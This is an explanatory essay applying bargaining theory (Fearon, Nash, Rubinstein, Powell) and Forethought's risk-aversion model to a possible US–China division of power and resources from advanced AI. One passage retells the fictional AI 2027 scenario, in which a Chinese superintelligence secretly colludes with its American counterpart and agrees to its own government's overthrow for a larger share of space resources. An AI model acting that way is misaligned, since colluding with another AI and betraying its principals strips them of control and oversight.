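# How the United States and China might divide influence over a world with advanced AI: bargaining by relative power

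## What would be divided, and what a deal would look like

Companies in the United States and China make the most capable AI systems. Researchers who expect these systems to become far more capable have asked how this will affect the balance between the two countries. One side could win a race for advanced AI, or the two could agree beforehand on how to share what it will bring. Bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how parties split the gains from an agreement, predicts that the shares will tend to follow relative power, meaning what each side could expect to get if the talks failed.

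*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example of such a bargain. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and both governments consider the two outcomes equally likely. They agree instead that each will control 5,000 units, whichever has the better AI, and they install automated systems to monitor and enforce the split. Each side's average holding is almost the same with or without the deal, but the deal removes the even chance of ending up with almost nothing. The units in the example are arbitrary, and it makes the strong assumptions that one side would win outright and that the two governments agree on the odds.

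Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary slightly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people.

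An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its case for expecting one on growth rates. Total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, the combined effort would grow much faster, and the paper expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, a country six months behind would be missing what is now five years of progress.

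That is why some researchers think a modest lead could turn into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. The winner of the 10,000 units in Forethought's example has such an advantage. Whether AI would confer one is disputed. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence, and might sometimes fail.

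A side's outside option, which economists also call the disagreement point, is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. In the example, it is an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which applies bargaining theory to people and AI systems, assumes that the division of resources depends on the outside option. A power-sharing deal is an agreement that fixes each side's share of future resources or influence.

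### What the two sides could divide

The United States and China could divide computing power, income from AI, military capability, a say in the rules for AI development, regional influence, and resources in space. Some of these are much easier to divide than others.

Computing power is easy to divide because inspectors can count chips and a treaty can allot them by the thousand. The AI models that run on them, by contrast, are files, and copying a file takes nothing away from the original holder. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls such models non-rivalrous for this reason and points out that the leader could share its best model with the laggard at effectively no cost. That would equalise the software, but a country with five times the chips could still run five times as many copies.

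Income is the most divisible item, because one government could promise the other any percentage of the tax it collects from AI companies.

Resources in space come close to that, and they are vastly larger. The sun gives off about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars. A treaty could split these resources 91:9 as easily as 50:50. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a legal obstacle, because it forbids states to claim celestial bodies as national territory, and it is unclear which private uses it permits. Space resources may also never become property. Forethought's 2026 paper considers a future in which a public body administers them collectively, in which case the parties could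 only trade influence over how that body uses them.

Influence over decisions is much harder to divide into fractions. Allocating votes, as international organisations often do, does not work with only two members. If the United States has 60% of the votes and China 40%, the United States wins every vote. If each has a veto, they have equal power to block decisions, however unequal they are otherwise. To get anything in between, they would have to let each side decide different questions, or take turns. Actual proposals have not always dealt with this problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a US–China agreement, contains "only half of a deal" because it lacks procedures for making decisions.

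Dividing military capability presents a different problem. Negotiators can count drones and missiles, but dividing them in a given proportion does not divide security in the same proportion. If attack is much easier than defence, the side with 55% of the drones may be able to destroy the other 45% and keep everything, while if defence is easier, a side with 20% may be quite safe. A decisive strategic advantage cannot be divided at all, because at most one state can have it.

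The United States and China could divide regional influence geographically to some extent, but they could not split sovereignty over Taiwan. Because the island makes most of the world's most advanced chips, a concession there would also shift computing power.

So distant things are easier to divide than the things governments fight over today. This seems to me a serious obstacle, though negotiators have a standard way around it, which is to give one side the indivisible thing and compensate the other with something divisible. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a grim example. Two superintelligent AIs, one American and one Chinese, bargain in secret. The stronger American side gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The Chinese AI, which doesn't care about China, also agrees to let the Americans overthrow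 the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of those resources.

### Three kinds of agreement

A limit on development restricts what both sides may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of arithmetic operations used in any AI training run. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. Forethought's 2025 essay mentions looser limits, such as a ceiling on the number of chips or power stations each country may build in a year.

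Under a benefit-sharing agreement, one side or both develop advanced AI and share part of the proceeds. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an analysis of why Washington might want to do this, lists national security benefits and "seats at the table" among the things it could share. Forethought's 2025 essay describes an ambitious variant in which China would let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone, and in exchange the United States would commit to sharing power and benefits afterwards and to protecting Chinese sovereignty. The recipient would depend on the giver's continued willingness to share, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* names credibility as a key challenge.

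In a division of lasting control, each side holds its share in its own right and could defend it, as with the 5,000 units each side gets in Forethought's example. This kind of deal is the most demanding for both parties, because they may be unable to correct a mistake in the terms.

These agreements overlap. In particular, a limit on development also affects relative power, even if the negotiators never discuss shares. In AI 2027, the leading American company comes to hold half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as its Chinese rival, and China wants a mutual slowdown because it fears an insurmountable American lead. If the two sides agreed to limit their chips, starting from 50 units for the United States and 10 for China, their relative power after five years would depend on the formula used to set the limits.

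| Rule for both sides | United States after five years | China after five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Growth of 20% a year | 124 | 25 | 5 to 1 |
| 10 new units a year | 100 | 60 | 1.7 to 1 |
| A ceiling of 50 units | 50 | 50 (if China can build them) | 1 to 1 |

All four rules treat the two countries identically on paper, but the first two preserve the American advantage, the third gradually reduces it, and the fourth eliminates it. Two governments that believe they are discussing safety would therefore also be bargaining over power, and the United States would have good reason to prefer the first two rules.

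*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies treaties enforced by devices built into AI chips. It reaches the related conclusion that even a country with an 80% chance of winning the race may gain by joining a treaty on equal terms, if the race is dangerous enough and the prize for winning is not too large. If equal terms don't persuade the leader to join, the country that is behind can offer concessions. In the example above, that would mean China accepting a 5 to 1 ratio to get any limit at all.

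### Who bargains

Neither government fully controls what it would be signing away in a deal, although bargaining models treat the United States and China as two players who each know what they want. In the United States, private companies build the AI models and run many of the data centres. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that AI companies could pre-empt or constrain governments' attempts to regulate them, and that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than the regulators do. China could rely on an American promise to cap training only as far as Washington can make these companies comply.

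AI 2027 imagines one way to gain that hold. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader. A committee of executives and officials, including the President, then supervises the consolidated project. In reality, Congress would also have a role, because a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A later president can usually withdraw from an agreement that was never submitted to the Senate.

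The Chinese government has firmer control over its companies, but it may not want the same things. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. A government that doubts advanced AI is coming will not give up much for a share in it. Beijing may care more about its own survival. Forethought's 2025 essay suggests that China might accept American leadership to avoid the risk of the United States winning and then dismantling the Communist Party's rule. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends on similar grounds that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the Chinese government's authority. Such a guarantee could matter more to the Chinese leadership than any share of the stars.

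Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought notes that this would give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. A deal between only the United States and China would divide things that these four countries partly control.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case for agreement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on collaboration, he favours starting early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but concedes that this is hard because few people yet see the project as important. In the meantime, he suggested a "common good principle", which differs from a division between two states in that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

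Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn gave more of the reasoning in the paper on public policy that they first drafted in 2016. They borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Since nobody knows who will build advanced AI first, and most people value an extra dollar less the richer they are, they concluded that an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains would generally be in people's interest. They thought the same held for power, since most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives. This reasoning may not carry over to governments, because a great power may have no point at which it has enough, comparable to a person's control over their own life.

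*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argued that agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them begins before the intelligence explosion does. Forethought's 2026 paper later applied the idea to the United States and China with explicit numbers. It describes deals between major powers as the most promising of the early agreements it covers, but also the least tractable. The idea remains a proposal by researchers. When the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS.

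### What decides the outcome

Four quantities determine whether a power-sharing deal is possible and what its terms would be. The first is each side's outside option, or what it expects to get without a deal, which sets the least it will accept. Both outside options depend heavily on the probability, usually written p, that the United States would prevail without a deal. A large American lead in months or chips doesn't necessarily mean a high p, because a country can be well ahead of its rival and still be unlikely to dominate it.

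A government's attitude to risk determines how much it would give up for certainty. Forethought's 2025 essay compares 80% of a very large pie with an 80% chance of the whole pie. The two are equal on average, but the essay considers the first much more desirable. Leaders who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them, and leaders who liked the gamble would prefer the second.

The expected shift in power is another obstacle, because terms that suit both sides today may not suit the side that is stronger in two years. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement once relative power has changed.

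Finally, a deal would need a means of enforcement, since no court or police force has authority over both governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines one substitute, in which the United States would give money or computing resources to a third party and get them back only if it kept its commitments. But the United States could wait until it recovered the deposit and then start a conflict. With powerful enough AI, it might also be able to steal the deposit back.

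## How bargaining models turn relative power into shares

The standard model of bargaining between rival states comes from research on war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war harms both sides. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree to those terms without fighting. So when they fight, something must have kept them from reaching that agreement.

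In the model, two states divide a pie of size 1. Here the pie is everything that advanced AI will bring, with a share x for the United States and 1 − x for China. If they reach no agreement, they fight, and the United States wins everything with probability p and gets nothing with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces the United States' payoff by c_A and China's by c_B, whoever wins. "Fighting" can mean a war or an all-out race, where the losses would include wasted money and a higher risk of an accident with the technology.

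Each side's outside option is its average winnings from a fight minus its costs:

- United States: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A
- China: 1 − p − c_B

The United States will accept any x above p − c_A. China will accept any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − c_B, which means any x below p + c_B. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is c_A + c_B, so as long as fighting costs something, there is a deal that both prefer to fighting.

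Suppose p = 0.7, c_A = 0.1 and c_B = 0.2. The United States expects 0.6 from a fight and China expects 0.1, so the bargaining range for the US share runs from 0.6 to 0.9. Fighting would destroy 0.3 of the pie, so the two outside options add up to only 0.7. An agreement lets the two sides share the 0.3 surplus.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, and both governments know this, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither government likes gambling for its own sake (if they dislike it, the range gets wider). Third, they can divide what they are bargaining over as finely as they want.

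The model measures losses from fighting relative to the stakes, which matters a good deal for AI. In Forethought's example, a country that lost everything it now owns in a fight would lose 10 units out of about 10,000, or 0.001 of the total. With even odds, the range of acceptable deals would run from 0.499 to 0.501. A deal would still be possible, but the governments would gain almost nothing from it unless they disliked the gamble itself or the fight could damage what they were fighting over.

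### Nash's solution

In the example, the United States could end up with any share from 0.6 to 0.9. Economists long attributed differences within such a range to bargaining ability. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, removed that factor by assuming that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences.

Nash then asked what conditions a reasonable agreement should meet. The parties should never settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. Finally, the result should not depend on the units used to measure each side's satisfaction. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside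 options.

Here the product is (x − p + c_A) × (p + c_B − x). The two gains always add up to the surplus, c_A + c_B, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each side gets half the surplus, and x is the midpoint of the range:

x = p + (c_B − c_A)/2

In the example, this comes to 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75. Each side gains 0.15, so the product of their gains is 0.0225. At a share of 0.7 or 0.8, the product would be only 0.02.

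The economist Rasmusen's intuition for equal gains is that the side with more to lose from a breakdown has less reason to be tough. At x = 0.85 the United States would be 0.25 better off than in a fight and China only 0.05, so China could hold out for more at little risk.

The formula shows how much each quantity matters.

| p | c_A | c_B | Bargaining range | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
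| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.75 |

The split shifts one for one with relative power. When p rises by 0.1, the United States can expect 0.1 more from a fight and China 0.1 less, so both ends of the range and its midpoint rise by 0.1.

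A side that suffers more from conflict gets less because it will accept worse terms to avoid it. When c_B rises from 0.2 to 0.3, China's outside option falls by 0.1. The surplus grows by the same amount and the two sides split it equally, so the American share rises by only 0.05. In the last row of the table, both sides' costs rise by 0.1 and the split does not change. A danger that threatens both countries equally, such as losing control of a superintelligent system, gives them more reason to agree but doesn't shift the terms toward either.

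This also gives each side a motive to make disagreement worse for the other. If the United States raised China's cost of conflict to 0.3 and its own to 0.15, the US share would rise from 0.75 to 0.775. Nash (1953) studied such threats in a model where each player first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) stresses that his result holds only if the threats are binding. A government that could drop its threat when the talks failed would gain nothing by making it.

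Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of conditions. Under their rule, each side gains in proportion to the most it could have gained without leaving the other worse off than in a fight. In the simple example, that maximum is 0.3 for both sides, so the rule also gives the United States 0.75. Suppose, however, that the United States could never receive more than 0.8, because no treaty could hand over some of what China holds. The maximum American gain falls to 0.2, while China's is still 0.3. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives the United States 0.72. Nash's still gives 0.75, because that deal remains available and ruling out deals that would not have been chosen doesn't change his result. A Chinese negotiator would certainly bring up the limit, but it is hard to say which rule is more reasonable.

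### Patience and the threat to walk away

Nash's approach leaves out the haggling. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled it as a series of alternating offers. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. This can go on forever, but both sides would rather have their share sooner.

Suppose each side values a share one round later at δ times the same share now, where δ is a little below 1. Let u be the share the proposer keeps. If the other side refuses, it becomes the proposer and can get u in the next round, which is worth δu to it today. So the proposer has to offer δu and has no reason to offer more. That gives 1 − u = δu, or u = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the other side 0.47. If offers follow each other quickly, δ is close to 1 and each side gets about half. They agree in the first round because both can work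 out in advance what they would get in later rounds.

The more patient side gets a larger share. If offers follow one another quickly and the United States discounts the future at 5% a year while China discounts it at 10%, the American share is 10/(5 + 10), or two-thirds. This calculation does not use the probability of winning a fight. A president who wanted a treaty before the next election would get worse terms than a counterpart who could wait.

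The split depends heavily on how the model represents impatience. If each side instead loses a fixed amount for every round of delay, a first proposer who loses less per round gets everything, even if the difference is tiny.

Relative power matters again once the parties can walk away. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would actually take it. Suppose haggling alone would give each country 0.5, while walking away to fight would give the United States 0.6 and China 0.1. The United States can ignore a Chinese threat to fight, because China would do worse by fighting than by accepting 0.5. The American threat is credible, because 0.6 is better than 0.5. China therefore has to offer 0.6, but no more, since at 0.6 the United States no longer gains by leaving. Nash's rule would have given the United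 States 0.75.

The two approaches differ for other values of p as well, with the costs still at 0.1 and 0.2.

| p | American share under Nash's rule | American share if outside options count only when a side would use them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

In the right-hand column, power has no effect when p is between 0.3 and 0.6, because neither side would do better by fighting. So a country can be clearly stronger and still get no more than half. Above 0.6, the American share rises one for one with p, as it does under Nash's rule, but the United States gets only what it could have won by fighting, and China gets the whole surplus.

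In an experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, this prediction did well against the usual method of putting the outside options straight into Nash's formula. But people bargaining in a laboratory are a rather weak guide to how governments behave, and the prediction depends on when a player can leave. In the basic model, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, Shaked found that the prediction no longer holds if a player can leave just after the other side has refused, as when someone makes a final offer by telephone and hangs up. Several outcomes then become possible, depending on whether the other side believes the threat to leave.

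Which approach fits the United States and China depends on how their talks would end. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers can lead to Nash's split if the parties are driven to agree by the risk that an outside event will end the talks after a refusal. The threat of no deal is then always credible, because nobody has to choose that outcome.

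A race for advanced AI looks more like this, because it continues during negotiations, and a breakthrough or a clash over Taiwan could end the talks without either government choosing to leave them. Starting a war, however, is a choice, so the right-hand column is the better guide in that case.

If both impatience and the risk of breakdown affect the talks, the United States' share falls between what it would get from each alone. Suppose both countries discount the future at 10% a year and the talks also have a 10% chance per year of breaking down. The formula in the survey then gives the United States a share of 0.625. As the risk of breakdown grows relative to impatience, the share approaches 0.75.

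### When power and benefits do not match

In both approaches, the parties divide something that neither side yet holds. Real states already have territory, markets and influence, which they keep while they negotiate. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) adds these existing holdings to the alternating-offers model and lets a state attack at any point instead of making another offer.

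Let q be the share of the benefits that the United States has now. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its present share, which for the United States means that p − c_A is greater than q. If p = 0.7, c_A = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the United States is dissatisfied, because it expects 0.6 from a fight. China then offers exactly 0.6 and the United States accepts. If q were 0.65, the United States would be satisfied and the shares would not change, even though its power of 0.7 would exceed its share. The two states cannot both be dissatisfied, because their expected payoffs from fighting would have to add up to more than the total benefits.

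With full information, war never occurs in this model because the satisfied state knows what it takes to appease the other. War can occur when each side is unsure of the other's costs. A generous offer makes an attack less likely, but it may give away more than the other side would have accepted. The satisfied state often prefers to offer less and accept some risk of war.

The risk of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. Powell considers a case where each side thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the gap is d, the probability of war is d − d² until the gap reaches 0.5, and 25% beyond that. A gap of 0.1 gives a 9% chance of war, and a gap of 0.3 gives 21%. These percentages depend on the assumption about costs. Powell's main finding, which is more general, is that war is least likely when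 the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power, as long as neither state likes risk.

Powell's model contradicts two older schools of thought, one holding that an even balance of power keeps the peace and the other that a clear imbalance does. In the model, two equally strong states that split the benefits 80% to 20% are more likely to go to war than two states where one has 90% of both the power and the benefits. Earlier statistical studies disagreed about which school was right, partly, Powell suggests, because they did not account for how the benefits were already divided.

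If advanced AI raised p from 0.5 to 0.7 while borders, treaties and markets stayed as they were, the chance of war in Powell's example would rise from zero to 16%. A deal that followed relative power would peacefully close the gap between each side's power and its share. This is the best argument for dividing influence by power, though it doesn't show that the division would be fair. *A Theory of Power Wars*, a more recent paper by Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), similarly argues that a key cause of war is a mismatch between military power, which determines what a side can take by force, and political power, which determines what it gets without fighting.

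Powell's model assumes that p is fixed and known to both sides, and that the terms of a deal do not affect power. A treaty that divided AI chips would break that last assumption. Powell's result also depends on what actions states can take. Fearon found no connection between the balance of power and the risk of war in an earlier model, in which one state changes the situation and the other must accept the change or fight. In Powell's model, by contrast, a state that uses force to change the status quo starts a war immediately. A government that secretly built a much more capable AI and then announced it would be closer to Fearon's case.

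### Why talks can fail when a deal exists

Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to fighting. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or one of them may be unable to credibly promise to keep the deal (the commitment problem). Fearon considered a third reason, that the thing in dispute cannot be divided, logically sound but less convincing.

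The simplest information problem is that both sides are too optimistic. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and China puts its own at 0.55. With the same costs as before, the United States will accept no less than a 0.7 share and China no less than 0.35. These add up to 1.05, so no division can satisfy both.

The two sides can fight even if they agree about power. Suppose both accept that p is 0.7, but the United States does not know how much a fight would hurt China. It thinks there is an 80% chance that c_B is 0.2 and a 20% chance that it is only 0.05. The United States can make one final demand. If it asks for 0.75, China will accept in either case. If it asks for 0.9, China will accept if its cost is high and fight if it is low. The larger demand gives the United States an average result of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so it makes that demand and runs a one-in-five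 risk of a fight.

The United States can't rely on China's own account of how much a war would harm China, because China would say the harm would be small whether or not this was true. Similarly, Russia warned German leaders in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but they expected some bluster and discounted the warning. A state can make its words more believable by doing something expensive or hard to back out of, such as mobilising troops or making a public threat that its own citizens would punish it for abandoning, but these steps can also make war more likely.

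Strength can be just as hard to reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies because it had better intelligence and had recently reformed its own. It could not use this knowledge to get better terms, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

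A country with a secret lead in AI would be in much the same position. It could prove its strength by showing its rival an unreleased system, but this might help the rival catch up or prepare a defence.

Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of p, but the historical record made him doubt that leaders reason this way. A rational leader whose adversary refuses to back down should suspect that the adversary is stronger than it looked, yet Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had drawn that conclusion in a crisis. Disagreements about power may therefore come more often from the difficulty of estimating it than from secrets. This is worrying for AI because nobody has seen a contest between two countries with superintelligent systems, so even experts who shared all their data could disagree widely about p.

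Indivisibility makes a settlement harder to reach because it rules out intermediate shares. Suppose the United States and China are contesting something only one of them can have, such as a decisive strategic advantage. The only possible shares are 0 and 1. Both fall outside the bargaining range of 0.6 to 0.9, so whichever side was to get nothing would rather fight.

States can get around indivisibility. Fearon mentions cash, trades across issues, taking turns and drawing lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. In the example, a lottery that gave the United States a 75% chance of the whole prize would be worth 0.75 to it and 0.25 to China, as in Nash's split. If China lost the draw, though, it would have nothing but could still expect 0.1 from a fight. The lottery works only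 if the loser cannot go back on it, so indivisibility becomes a commitment problem.

Fearon thinks issues are more often indivisible because politics makes them so. For example, a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but that would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically.

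### What the models leave out

The models assume that whoever decides on a conflict bears all its costs, but in reality the people who decide often bear few of them. Fearon regards this as very important in practice but deliberately sets it aside. In the formulas, if American leaders bore none of the costs, c_A would in effect be zero. The range would shrink to between 0.7 and 0.9, leaving less room for a deal, and the American share under Nash's rule would rise to 0.80. If the leaders stood to gain from the conflict, c_A would be negative, and the range could disappear. A 2023 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the bargaining model first and covers domestic incentives, the differences between democracies and autocracies, and the psychology of leaders separately.

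Honour does not appear in the models either, since the two sides care only about the size of their shares. Fearon comes closest when he discusses reputation, where a state may fight a war it could have settled because a concession would encourage others to make demands. Some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A state protecting its reputation is still thinking about future gains, but a government might also refuse a small share because accepting it would be humiliating. Suppose that this humiliation made any share below half worth 0.2 less to China. China would then reject anything below 0.3, even though it expects only 0.1 from a fight, and the range of US shares acceptable to both sides would shrink to between 0.6 and 0.7.

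Finally, adding a third party can make the models' outcome indeterminate. Shaked worked out a version of the alternating-offers model in which three players take turns proposing a split and both other players must agree. If each player values a share in the next round at least half as much as the same share now, rational play can lead to any division, including one where a single player gets everything.

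Competition for a partner has a similar effect. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. If the item is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to the other, the usual result is a sale to the first buyer for 6, because the seller prefers the rival offer to half of 10. They find that, without further assumptions about the players' behavior, rational play can also lead to any price from 5 to 10, to costly delay, or to a sale to the buyer who values the item less. Taiwan and the other countries that supply the chip industry are like the seller, with the United States and China as the buyers. These suppliers' choices could change p as well as the terms, which no two-player formula can account for.

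## Why not knowing who will win makes a deal attractive

When the prize is worth 10,000 units and each side would lose only 10 by fighting, the wish to avoid those losses leaves almost no room for a deal by itself. The range of deals both governments would accept is far wider if both are averse to risk, and Forethought's paper on early agreements shows how much wider.

In the paper's model, the winner again gets 10,000 units and the loser 1. Fighting uses up no resources, so the only gain from a deal is removing the risk. Both governments value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase adds the same satisfaction, or utility. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

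The model measures utility as the base-10 logarithm of a side's resources, so 1 unit has a utility of 0 and 10,000 units a utility of 4. The United States wins with probability p, and its expected utility without a deal is 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p. China's is 4(1 − p). To convert these back into resources, ask what guaranteed amount would have the same utility. This is the certainty equivalent:

- United States: 10^(4p)
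- China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each government values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 10^2, or 100, units, even though the gamble pays about 5,000 on average. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units to be as well off as without a deal, so the surplus is 9,800. The American share could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. They could spend 9,000 units on monitoring each other, take 500 each, and both still prefer the deal.

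The United States and China can remove the risk completely because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The total is the same whoever wins, so they only have to agree on how to share it. They could not insure each other this way against a disaster that hit both, such as losing control of a superintelligent system.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Because a surplus of 98% is so large, the table shows how it changes with two assumptions: how the governments value resources and how much the loser keeps. The odds of winning are even in every case. Square-root utility is a milder form of risk aversion than logarithmic utility, and a government with linear utility cares only about the average amount it gets. The last column shows the highest chance of winning each side can give itself and still accept half.

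| Utility | Winner and loser get | Certainty equivalent for each side | Surplus | Highest own chance at which a side accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10,000 and 1 | 100 | 98% | 92.5% |
| Logarithmic | 9,000 and 1,000 | 3,000 | 40% | 73% |
| Square root | 10,000 and 1 | 2,550 | 49% | 70% |
| Square root | 9,000 and 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 62% |
| Linear | either | 5,000 | 0% | 50% |

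The result depends heavily on the loser's single unit. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the certainty equivalent is the square root of the product of the two outcomes, so raising the loser's holding from 1 unit to 100 would raise it tenfold. If the loser got nothing, the logarithm would be minus infinity, and a government would accept any guaranteed share, however small, to avoid even the slightest chance of losing. No real government would do that, which is a reason not to take the exact figure seriously.

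The assumption that one side must win matters less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that neither side gains a decisive strategic advantage and they end up with 5,000 units each without a deal. The certainty equivalent rises from 100 to about 707, and the surplus is still 86%. People who doubt that AI would give either side such an advantage still have a reason to want the deal, as long as they think it could.

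A deal can also be possible when both sides are very overconfident. In Fearon's model, the two sides could not agree on a division when the United States put its chance of winning at 80% and China put its own at 55%. Here, even if both put their own chance at 80%, each would demand only 1,585 units, leaving about 68% of the pie unclaimed. An even split fails only when one side rates its chance above about 92.5%, and the two can still agree on an uneven split if the other side is less confident. No division works if both are above that level. With square-root utility, the limit falls to 70%, which two proud governments could easily exceed.

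So the case for a deal depends heavily on whether states really get diminishing returns from vast resources. There is some reason to think they do. A state that fell from 10 units to 1 would probably lose its independence, and its leaders would lose power. It is much harder to name something a government badly wants that it could get with 10,000 units but not with 5,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on a similar judgement when it assumes that both countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of everything.

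Economists who study treaties often assume that states are neutral towards risk. Finus and Pintassilgo do so in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* because the players "are governments and not individuals". This is reasonable for most policy, since a government makes many bets and the results tend to average out. But a contest for lasting control would happen only once, and a government that lost would have no later bets with which to recover.

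Rivalry is a more serious difficulty. If each government cares about the gap between its own holdings and the other's, one side's gain is the other's loss, and there is no surplus to share. A government that wants above all to come first may even prefer the gamble to an equal split. Ideology can have a similar effect, because a government that hoped to spread its way of life to as many stars as possible might value the second 5,000 units as much as the first. The logarithm probably describes how much a government fears defeat better than how much it wants to gain.

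The model also raises a problem for proposals to stop AI development. Both countries hold 10 units today, which have a utility of 1, while the gamble at even odds has a utility of 2. Each would therefore prefer a race to a freeze, unless it put its own chance of winning below 25%. The power-sharing deal beats both because it lets the pie grow. If the race could end in a catastrophe that left each side with 1 unit, both would prefer a freeze to a race once the risk of catastrophe exceeded 50%. A catastrophe worse than defeat would lower that threshold.

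Doubt about the technology itself can also make a freeze more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who can race to superintelligence or pause. When both are confident that it can be built and do not greatly fear a catastrophe, the laggard becomes desperate and the frontrunner self-confident. A pause is rational for both in more cases when they are moderately uncertain whether anyone can build it, or when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

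### Why both sides might prefer to sign early

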